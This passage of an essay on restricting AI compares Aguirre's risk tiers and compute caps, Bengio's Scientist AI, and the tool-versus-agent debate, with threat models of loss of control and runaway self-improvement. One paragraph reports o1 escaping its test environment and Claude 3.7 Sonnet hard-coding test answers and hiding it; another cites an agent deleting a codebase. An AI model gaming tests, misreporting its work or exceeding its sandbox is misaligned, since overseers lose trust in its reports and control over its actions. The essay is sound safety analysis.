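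His draft safety standards set a threshold for each dimension. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general system means a broad range of tasks. The number of dimensions in which a system is strong determines its risk tier, from 0 to 3.

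The table applies these thresholds to seven systems. Aguirre gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the language model GPT-4 as examples. He also mentions o3, a later OpenAI model, but rates it only for intelligence. The lawn mower and the car come from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which uses the same dimensions. The ratings of the research agent and the method proposer follow from the definitions.

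| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Robotic lawn mower | Strong | Weak | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| o3 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| Research agent that plans and runs its own experiments | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |
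| The method proposer from the company with four specialists | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |

The Singapore Consensus considers the risk of losing control of a self-driving car negligible, even if the car makes life-and-death decisions by itself and drives better than any person, because driving is all it can do. Aguirre would keep such cars under the regulations that already apply to them. He also points out that driving is less narrow than it looks, since a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road.

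The line between a chatbot and a research agent is much less stable. Developers mostly kept early chatbots from acting on their own because the models were too unreliable for complex tasks. A more reliable model becomes a research agent once someone runs it in a loop with tools. The definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, so a chatbot built on such a model arguably belongs in tier 3 even while it only answers questions. The Singapore Consensus notes that the most advanced systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, so this problem matters more now than when Aguirre drew up the tiers.

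### The limits Aguirre proposes

In tier 1, developers can train a system freely but may need approval to deploy it, depending on its risks and uses. In tier 2, they must register with a national authority before training and pass independent safety audits before deployment. In tier 3, they need approval before training starts. They must then guarantee, with evidence, that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and include an off switch that nobody can remove.

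Aguirre's rules would not strictly forbid the dangerous combination, but they would demand guarantees that he believes nobody can yet give. That would prevent anyone from building full AGI under present conditions, which is what he wants. Because regulation takes years, he would first rely on liability. Developers of a system strong in all three dimensions would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. They could escape this stricter liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, that it uses relatively little computation, or that they can guarantee its safety.

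Tier 4 bans outright any model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and any system that runs at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap is about fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4, which in turn took about a hundred thousand times as much as AlphaFold, so narrow systems have plenty of room. The speed limit applies to all the connected networks and software that contribute to an output, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting one large system into several specialized systems that exchange results.

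Aguirre thinks people would give up little. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or play games, are already narrow. He argues that physicists need good tools to do better physics and don't need an artificial physicist. Developers could also use half of a computing budget to train a general model and the other half to train it further in a few fields, giving it superhuman skill in those fields and nearly human general knowledge. Like Drexler, he would combine such components into larger systems under human control. If some benefits do require AGI, people can still pursue them later, but they may not be able to undo a disaster.

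### Keeping a system weak in one dimension

These rules work only if developers can strengthen a system in one dimension without strengthening it in the others. Aguirre warns that a large increase in any of the three tends to raise the other two. In particular, it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests giving such systems poor planning ability, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do.

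The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits, reproduces his diagram and proposes a way to limit each dimension. To limit autonomy, it recommends sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can affect the outside world. It cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025 as an example of what can go wrong without sandboxing.

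It recommends limiting generality through machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in chosen high-risk domains. Researchers have had persistent trouble making the suppression robust. Even where it works, it removes only a small part of a model's generality. A chatbot that has lost its knowledge of pathogens can still write software, interpret contracts and plan a business.

To limit intelligence, the Consensus recommends using systems only as capable as the job requires, since many everyday requests don't need the most advanced model. This is sensible for summaries and simple factual questions, but less useful for AI research, where a company gains most from having the most intelligent system available.

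The Consensus acknowledges that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Its steering committee included Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre is also affiliated with. The Consensus's use of the three dimensions is therefore a sign that the idea has spread, but not strong independent evidence for it.

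### Self-design in the permitted region

By these definitions, the method proposer belongs in tier 1 with AlphaFold and the lawn mower, because it only makes suggestions. But in Chalmers's argument, skill at designing AI is enough for a runaway if someone acts on the designs. The three dimensions measure how independently, broadly and well a system works, but they don't measure what people use the work for, so a self-design task counts the same as a calculation task of equal difficulty.

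Aguirre partly answers this. He would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That would rule out a research agent that retrains itself, but probably not a system that only proposes ideas for people to carry out. He also says that an AI with expertise in virology should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Regulators could make the same exception for AI research, but they would then be regulating by subject as well as by combination of abilities, which would bring the scheme closer to task segmentation.

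His main defence against runaway self-improvement is the cap on computation. The cap is stricter than it first appears because a model's total includes every computation whose result could have affected the model. If the training used another AI system's output, that system's own training counts too, and so on back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input.

Suppose each model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and designs its successor without human changes. Read literally, the rule gives the second model a total of at least 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the tenth model reaches the cap of 10²⁷. A fully automatic chain would have to stop there, but one in which researchers substantially revise every design could continue, because each revision stops the earlier computation from counting toward the total. The rule thus encourages companies to keep people involved in designing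 each model.

Ten generations may still be too many if each model is much better at design than the last. Generations would also be hard to count now that AI systems write most of the code at AI companies. Almost every new model would inherit computation from earlier ones, and auditors would have to decide which human edits were significant.

Better algorithms weaken the cap too. Aguirre cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, a hundredth of the limit. He acknowledges that a cap wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved this quickly, and he would let an international agency lower it. But the method proposer is designed to find such savings, so his lightly regulated tier 1 includes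 systems that could make the cap obsolete.

### Bengio's alternative

Bengio and colleagues consider intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness dangerous in combination. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent, while an AI system with internet access has many. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if its designers give one category twice the weight of another.

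The group claims that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. This scheme splits Aguirre's autonomy into what a system can do and what it is trying to do, and treats narrowness as a limit on intelligence. A system can then be both general and superhuman, provided it isn't trying to achieve anything.

Bengio and colleagues regard narrow agents as a reasonable but weaker option. A narrow system is unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, and its designers can also restrict its actions to its own domain, such as driving a car or operating laboratory equipment. A safe general system could help produce narrow ones by generating training data that covers a single domain and excludes persuasion and hacking. In Drexler's 2015 plan, specialists also come from a more general AI.

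However, the group still sees dangers if narrow agents try to preserve themselves. Several might collude, or one might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. An agent specialized in AI research seems most likely to create such versions, since it would need no knowledge from outside its domain. The group concludes that the safest AI is one that isn't an agent.

### How Scientist AI would work

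The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data. An *inference machine*, a neural network, uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct.

The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to theories that are short. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten additional bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. If D is the data, the ideal probability of answer Y to question X is an average over all theories T, weighted by how probable each one is:

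P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

For example, suppose two equally short theories about a new drug fit the trial results equally well. One gives the drug a 90 per cent chance of damaging a patient's liver, and the other gives it a 2 per cent chance. An ordinary neural network might learn either theory and confidently output its figure. Scientist AI should output 46 per cent, the average of the two. Since nobody can list every possible theory, the inference machine learns to approximate the average.

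The design also avoids imitating people. Language models learn to continue human writing, and human writers have goals, including self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead treat a piece of writing as an event to explain. If someone wrote that a bridge is safe, one explanation is that the bridge is safe, and another is that the writer wanted to sell it. The system could learn a lot about deception without being deceptive.

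Bengio and colleagues add several measures to stop goals from emerging. Training uses a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the outside world. The system keeps no memory between questions. Each question has a single correct probability, so the system can't choose among equally correct answers according to their effects. People can also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which prevents self-fulfilling predictions about events such as elections.

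### Results in 2026

Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue this approach, have since worked out a formal safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates probabilities and an Explainer that suggests intermediate statements for it to consider, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. Ordinary software around them withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount.

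The central result is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the safeguard, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. As a rough illustration, if a plan needed thirty independent errors, each with an even chance of occurring, all thirty would happen together about once in a billion times.

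Such coordination would become more likely if training rewarded the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the consequences of using a prediction never influence training. They also assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among the possible ones, which they argue for but do not prove.

The result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also relies on a process for converting raw text into records of who claimed what, and the paper gives requirements for this process but no finished method.

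Ordinary language models may already have one property the design needs. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether each of seven models gives probabilities that are consistent with one another. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent chance to a source being careful, and a 90 per cent chance to a report being true if the source is careful and 50 per cent if not. It should then put the report's overall chance of being true at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 per cent.

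Potash asked for each of these figures in a separate conversation, so that the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than two percentage points away from the values implied by their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were much less consistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions.

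This is encouraging for Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan to adapt an existing language model as a safety check on other systems. But consistent answers can still be wrong. On the log-odds scale that Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the truth as from the values implied by its other answers. Consistency doesn't show that a model lacks goals either, and companies already use models from the GPT and Claude families as agents.

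### Asking a predictor for a better training method

A predictor without goals could still be used for self-design. Someone could describe a hundred possible training methods, ask how likely each is to beat the current one, and try those with the highest probabilities. Bengio and colleagues intend this kind of use, since one of the three main uses they propose for Scientist AI is to help people build superintelligent AI more safely.

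They would first ask it whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An agent with hidden goals might recommend code with a back door that people couldn't detect. The group also thinks the world may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent for protection against a rogue one. Like Drexler, they accept that AI will help to design AI, and they want the AI that does this to be trustworthy.

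They also describe a research cycle that would suit this work. Scientist AI weighs competing theories and proposes the experiments that should best distinguish between them. People carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results become new data. Laboratory work limits the speed of this cycle in biology, but many experiments in AI research are computations, so a company could automate that step and run the cycle much faster.

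Chalmers thought the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would fail to happen was that the systems lacked the motivation for it. Scientist AI is meant to lack that motivation, but people can supply it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. In the same way, a company that wants better AI can keep asking for better training methods.

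To prevent misuse, the Scientist AI proposal would have another copy of the system block answers that are too likely to cause harm, with laws and treaties as further protection. This should work well for a request to design a bioweapon, where a single answer could do great damage. It is harder to apply to AI research, which usually advances through many small improvements. Suppose the safeguard blocks any answer that adds more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each new training method adds 0.1 per cent. Every method would pass, but fifty of them would together add nearly 5 per cent. To prevent this, the safeguard would have to assess each method as part of the whole sequence it belongs to.

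The 2026 proof by Bengio and colleagues may not cover such a sequence, because it excludes any process in which the results of using one Predictor influence the selection of later ones. A company would break this condition if it let a Predictor propose training methods and kept the methods whose resulting models performed best in use. It might satisfy the condition by judging every new Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed dataset. But a company competing for customers has a strong reason to judge its models by how they perform in use.

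## The case that general agents will win

The main objection to restricted AI of any kind is also based on competition for customers. The objection is that people will prefer systems that act for themselves and can do many kinds of work, so developers who stick to restricted systems will lose to those who don't. Restricted systems can be tools, which leave the acting to people, or specialists, which work in only one domain. The dispute began with tools, and several of the arguments are much stronger against tools than against specialists.

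### Karnofsky's tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such AI would have to be an agent rather than a tool. His example of a tool, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

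Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the action to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Whenever programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can choose to build the tool. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

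Karnofsky imagined such a tool with general intelligence, and he thought people could even use it for self-improvement. They would plug it into a process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and delivers a new tool. If the tool needed more data, it would explain what to collect and why. Once people had seen that the process worked as intended, they could stop reviewing some of these requests.

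That last suggestion is sensible, but following it also turns a tool into an agent. Each time people drop a check because it seldom changes anything, the system does a little more on its own. Karnofsky also considered whether people would deliberately build agents to outrace their rivals. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that most software acts without anyone's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. Programs that offer users suggestions seem typical only because they are the ones people notice.

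### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar economic argument. People want results and settle for advice when they can't get them. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, and an investor who asks which stock to buy wants to make money. A system that delivers the result is worth more to them than one that explains how to get it.

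Requiring a person to approve each action also slows a system down. If human approval takes up half the time of each share-trading decision, improving the program can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. Rivals who trade without the check would win easily. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a greater share of the delay, so a company may eventually prefer an autonomous system that is worse in other respects.

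A person working with an AI may eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

Companies can gain from systems that pursue results, as YouTube did with its recommendations. An earlier version predicted which video a user would watch next. Its replacement used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices, so it accounted for how each recommendation would affect what the user did later. Its lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

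Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

The economic pressure to use agents depends on the product. A mathematician who wants a proof is finished once the theorem prover prints it, so an agent could add little. A bridge takes far longer to build than an engineer takes to approve the design, so removing the approval step would save little time. In AI research, however, the company wants a better model, and the method proposer's suggestions are useless until someone tries them. If computers can run the experiments, the person who approves each one soon becomes the slowest part of the process. The economic argument for agents is therefore stronger for self-design than for calculation tasks, and self-design is the work that task segmentation most needs to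 restrict.

### Choosing as a part of intelligence

Gwern's other argument, if it is right, applies even to the theorem prover. It is that agents will be better than tools at pure inference, because a system learns and reasons more efficiently when it can choose how to do so. Gwern treats these choices as actions and finds them at every level of a neural network's work:

- While it answers a question, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
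- During training, a system can choose which examples to study next and how strongly to adjust the network after each.
- It can ask for new data, and pick the examples from which it would learn the most.
- It can choose the settings and the architecture of the network itself.
- It can run experiments in the outside world and learn from the results.

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a part fails. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand trials to find it to within a degree. If the engineer instead tests at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, ten trials are enough. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form, in which the number of examples a learner needs to reduce its error to ε is proportional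 to 1/ε if they arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε) if it can choose them.

A system that makes its own choices can also learn things that its original data doesn't contain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional player. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can play very badly against a strategy so poor that people never try it.

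Gwern admits that systems with all these choices are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and don't always learn from less data. But Gwern expects them to perform better in the end, probably by a growing margin as computers improve and tasks get harder.

This is a convincing case against AI that can't choose anything. However, most of the choices on the list give a system no power over the world. A theorem prover that chooses which lemma to try next still only proves theorems. AlphaGo, one of Gwern's clearest examples of a system that improved by acting, experimented only on a Go board. It is a specialist in a closed environment, which is what task segmentation recommends.

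The exception is the prover's choice of its own design. A prover that can't redesign itself will probably fall behind one that can, unless the improvements come from elsewhere. In the company with four specialists, the method proposer could supply them. If no AI system may work on AI, only people can supply them, and the prover will improve at the pace of human research.

### A short proof and its assumptions

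Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it works as a tool. When acting doesn't help, it does just as well as the tool, and when acting helps, it can do better. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(x) is the value of doing x, then:

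max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T

The best option in a set can't get worse when someone adds more options.

Gwern says the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it works for long enough that the gains from exploring outweigh the losses. Gwern adds that someone could accept the proof and still think the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent.

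These assumptions can decide whether an agent is better than a tool in practice. Suppose a tool's advice is worth $100 per job. An agent that acts on its own is worth $120 on nine jobs out of ten, but does $200 of damage on the tenth. It averages $88 per job, less than the tool. An agent that recognised the tenth job and only gave advice there would average $118. The proof is about this ideal agent, but a buyer has to choose among agents that exist. An agent also has to learn when to stop, and the mistakes it makes while learning are harmless in Go but can injure patients in surgery.

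The same reasoning would prove that a generalist always does at least as well as a specialist, since it can choose to do only the specialist's work. That may be true with unlimited training and computing power, but when both are limited, the specialist may be better because its developers used all of them on one task.

### How a tool might become an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, which include the tool itself. The tool may be more capable than anything else they own, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal. This plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. Even without an explicit recommendation, a complicated plan could turn the tool into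 an agent as a by-product, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it advises.

One commenter objected that a tool given a finite task, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, wouldn't create an agent that goes on forever. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The discussion did not settle how far the argument applies to real systems.

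Armstrong's problem applies most to planners that can suggest almost anything. A bridge-design system that returns only drawings and load tables can't recommend its own conversion into an agent, because its output has no place for such a proposal. Limiting a system to a narrow task therefore gives some protection that a ban on acting does not.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect agents to emerge from training whether or not anyone wants them. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. By their definition in *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings.

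A system that gives up at the first obstacle won't finish a large engineering project, so training that rewards finished projects also rewards persistence. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models also weren't very good at long tasks.

As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on problems, for instance by writing code that simply returned the answers a test expected. Some users reported that it also hid the cheating.

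These incidents show that training for success can produce persistence nobody asked for. But they involve general models, and they don't show that a theorem prover would develop aims outside mathematics. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a mind could match the whole output of humanity without some tenacity, but no single specialist has to do that. One reader of Soares's essay was inclined to accept the argument as it applies to planning, where a system must keep recovering from surprises, but was less sure about design. A prover could persist through thousands of failed attempts at a lemma without knowing that people exist. The more immediate danger is that it would learn to exploit a bug in the program that checks its proofs, much as Claude exploited its tests.

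### What specialists gain and lose

None of these arguments shows that a system has to be general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it does in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. He says a modern economy contains too many kinds of work for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and even if someone could, some of the tasks would change before the software was finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would therefore have great advantages. Bostrom adds that software development is one of the tasks people would most like to automate, and that a system able to do it well might rapidly improve itself.

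The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the advantages of both specialised and general systems in a 2021 report on the risk of AI systems that seek power. In favour of specialised systems, he notes that developers can optimise a system more heavily for a single function. The best standalone cameras and torches, for example, are better than the ones in a phone. Human economies also benefit from the division of labour, and developers can probably shape an AI system for a particular task much more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person.

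Specialists may also be safer. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is good at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. Such a system seems much less dangerous than one that can do everything, and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that a specialist can still be very dangerous if its speciality is, say, hacking or designing viruses.

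Carlsmith observes that employers value some people, including chief executives and personal assistants, for their breadth. A general robot can keep working when a factory changes its product, whereas specialised robots might need replacing. One system can also be cheaper to create and store than many, which is why people carry a phone instead of several separate devices. Coordination is also easier when a single assistant handles email, scheduling and travel.

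Carlsmith also expects the available training methods to favour generality. Some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, offer too few examples for an AI to learn from directly. Developers may do better to train a general system on plentiful data first and then adapt it. His example was GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then learn specific tasks such as coding.

These advantages differ a lot between tasks. Flexibility is valuable to a personal assistant, whose work changes every day, but less so to a theorem prover, whose task stays the same. Training methods matter for both, because even a prover may benefit from what a general model has learned elsewhere. Carlsmith also advises caution about any claim that a task requires a certain ability because, in his view, people have often been wrong to assume that an AI system will need an ability that humans use for the same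 job.

### Two replies

Drexler answers the claim that general agents would be irresistibly valuable by considering what people would use them for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these jobs requires every ability, and a coordinating service could offer customers all the other services through one seamless interface. He therefore argues that anyone who thinks a general agent could do more has either misunderstood his model or must deny that such a range of services is possible.

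He also sees commercial value in keeping the systems separate. Customers can compare proposals from competing systems and have one system look for faults in another's work. A single agent that does everything would give them no independent check.

Drexler can accept most of what Gwern writes about the value of acting, since his services include agents with bounded tasks. They differ more over strategic decisions, which Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand over to AI. This is plausible while such decisions are rare and the work between them is slow. A board that takes a day to approve a year-long project adds less than 0.3 per cent to the total time. If AI shortens the project to a day, the same approval doubles the total time. Drexler's position therefore weakens as AI gets faster, and he expects AI research in particular to become very fast.

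The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern's argument from intelligence. He agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that humans must always stay in the loop. But he thinks training a model to make predictions on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He describes a chatbot like GPT-3.5 as a predictor, the "intelligence forklift" that used 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a light adapter that makes it useful for a particular purpose.

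If Barak is right that systems don't need to act in order to become intelligent, Gwern's second argument is much weaker. But his first is stronger, because if the adapter is light, anyone who has the predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra work. Barak's view also doesn't support the case for specialists, since the predictor, which supplies most of the intelligence, is general. And his figure describes a model from before developers began to put much more effort into reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o1.

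### What happened between 2016 and 2026

For several years after Gwern's 2016 essay, the market seemed to support Karnofsky's view. The most capable general systems were language models that mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers, though they were far more general than most advocates of specialised tools had expected. Gwern had written that a tool can't improve itself and merely gives its best guess from the data it has. Yet that kind of training, on enough text, gave language models an enormous range of abilities and taught them to imitate agents. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern says that the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents.

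Companies then set out to turn these models into agents. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google announced their own agents. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this much as Gwern would, saying that users want agents and investors are excited about them.

People left the process gradually. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) notes that several popular coding agents, including Cursor's, worked inside a programmer's editor and were designed to keep the programmer involved. But it was already clear that keeping people involved slowed the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took substantially less time than human workers on all the tasks it covered, which included matching invoices, analysing budgets and designing a logo. Speed doesn't measure the quality of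 the work, but the faster an agent works, the larger the share of the total time a human check takes.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the clearest measure of the shift. Stein classified 177,436 functions that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents use these functions through the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Programmers call the functions "tools", but in a different sense from Karnofsky's. Some read data, some analyse it, and others change something, for example by editing a file or sending money.

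Functions that change something rose from 27 to 65 per cent of usage over those sixteen months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose functions, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Most actions were of medium importance, like editing files, but use of functions for financial transactions was growing fast.

Stein estimated usage from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called each function. They also leave out private systems and people who only ask a chatbot for advice. Even so, the change is large and in the direction Gwern predicted.

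Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well, though agents arrived only once general models were good enough to trust with actions. The argument from intelligence has a more mixed record. Learning to predict static data gave the models most of their breadth, as Barak thought, but training by trial and error then made them better at hard tasks. Karnofsky was right that the same system can work as a tool or an agent, but this has made tools less stable than he hoped, because a developer can switch from one to the other whenever that is profitable. People turned tools into agents without any encouragement from the tools, so the change did not require Armstrong's scenario.

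Drexler was right that bounded tasks would provide much of the value. Developers sell agents that write code or handle invoices, and these agents are useful without modifying themselves. But they run on general models, for much the reason Carlsmith gave.

Software accounts for 67 per cent of the functions that Stein counted and 90 per cent of the downloads. Agents have spread fastest in work done entirely on computers, where a program can often test the result within minutes. Much AI research is this kind of work. A company that kept its method proposer as a tool would give up speed where its rivals could gain the most from agents. It would give up less by keeping its theorem prover as a specialist, as long as general models don't become better at proofs as well.

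## Whether abilities can be kept apart

Task segmentation assumes that an AI system can become extremely good at one kind of work while staying poor at others. If skill at mathematics always brought skill at everything else, any superhuman theorem prover would also be good at hacking, strategy and AI research. Whether abilities are linked in this way depends partly on what intelligence is and partly on how present systems learn.

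### Intelligence as a single quantity

In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". He also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Elephants have bigger brains than mice, and squirrels are faster than turtles, but this gives neither elephants nor squirrels a decisive advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*.

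Both sides agree that intelligence has no single scale. MIRI points out that Bostrom accepts this too. He wrote that even if someone could establish that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. MIRI expects even a general AI to have uneven abilities. For example, it would probably be better at electrical engineering than at impressionist painting, because engineering helps with far more goals.

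MIRI denies that a runaway requires a single scale of intelligence, since Chalmers's second argument needs only an ability, such as programming, that an AI can use to improve that same ability. It replaces the dispute about intelligence with five more specific questions. The most important one for dividing AI is whether other abilities would grow along with the self-improving one or lag far behind. An AI might improve its programming again and again while its understanding of physics and psychology hardly changed, and no definition of intelligence can settle whether that would happen.

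A large advantage in one respect may be enough to matter. Davis remarks that running an AI faster only saves time. In reply, MIRI imagines AI scientists who are no better than human scientists except that they think a million times faster, so they would get through about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

Gaps in an AI's abilities may also be temporary. Davis assumes that anyone who builds a general AI will have to solve computer vision along the way. MIRI suggests that people might instead build a blind AI and have it invent computer vision. A system that was excellent at AI research could help people fill other gaps in the same way, so AI research is the most important ability to leave out.

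In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take Davis's side of the argument much further. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They see no non-arbitrary way to weigh the many possible goals and environments against one another. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number.

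They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that because intelligence has no single scale, it can't be what grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion. This is a strong objection to some versions of Good's argument, but not to the idea of a runaway in programming ability. The objection could be extended if programming isn't a single ability either, and MIRI allows that it might split into parts, such as searching for code that meets certain constraints and testing the candidates efficiently.

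If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, nothing in the concept of intelligence prevents an excellent theorem prover from being bad at everything else. However, their view makes task segmentation harder to enforce. They see no sharp break between narrow and general systems, so a rule that applied only to general ones would need an arbitrary cutoff. They also warn against judging a system's overall abilities from its performance on one kind of task. If a prover writes bad emails, a company would still have to test directly whether it can design neural networks.

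One view is that the more weakly different abilities correlate, the more information a single scale discards. Researchers can measure how strong these correlations are in the AI systems that companies build.

### Scores that rise together

The abilities of AI models correlate strongly on the usual tests. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares how models rank on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

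Other researchers look for a common factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the best such factor would account for only about a tenth of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that accounts for 75 per cent, based on 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports one that accounts for 90 per cent, based on 19 models and five benchmarks. The figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

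Benchmark scores are correlated partly because recent models are better than early ones at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank models released years apart in the same order. Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark and compared each model with the level expected for its release date. The common factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, so models that were ahead of their time in one subject were usually ahead in the others.

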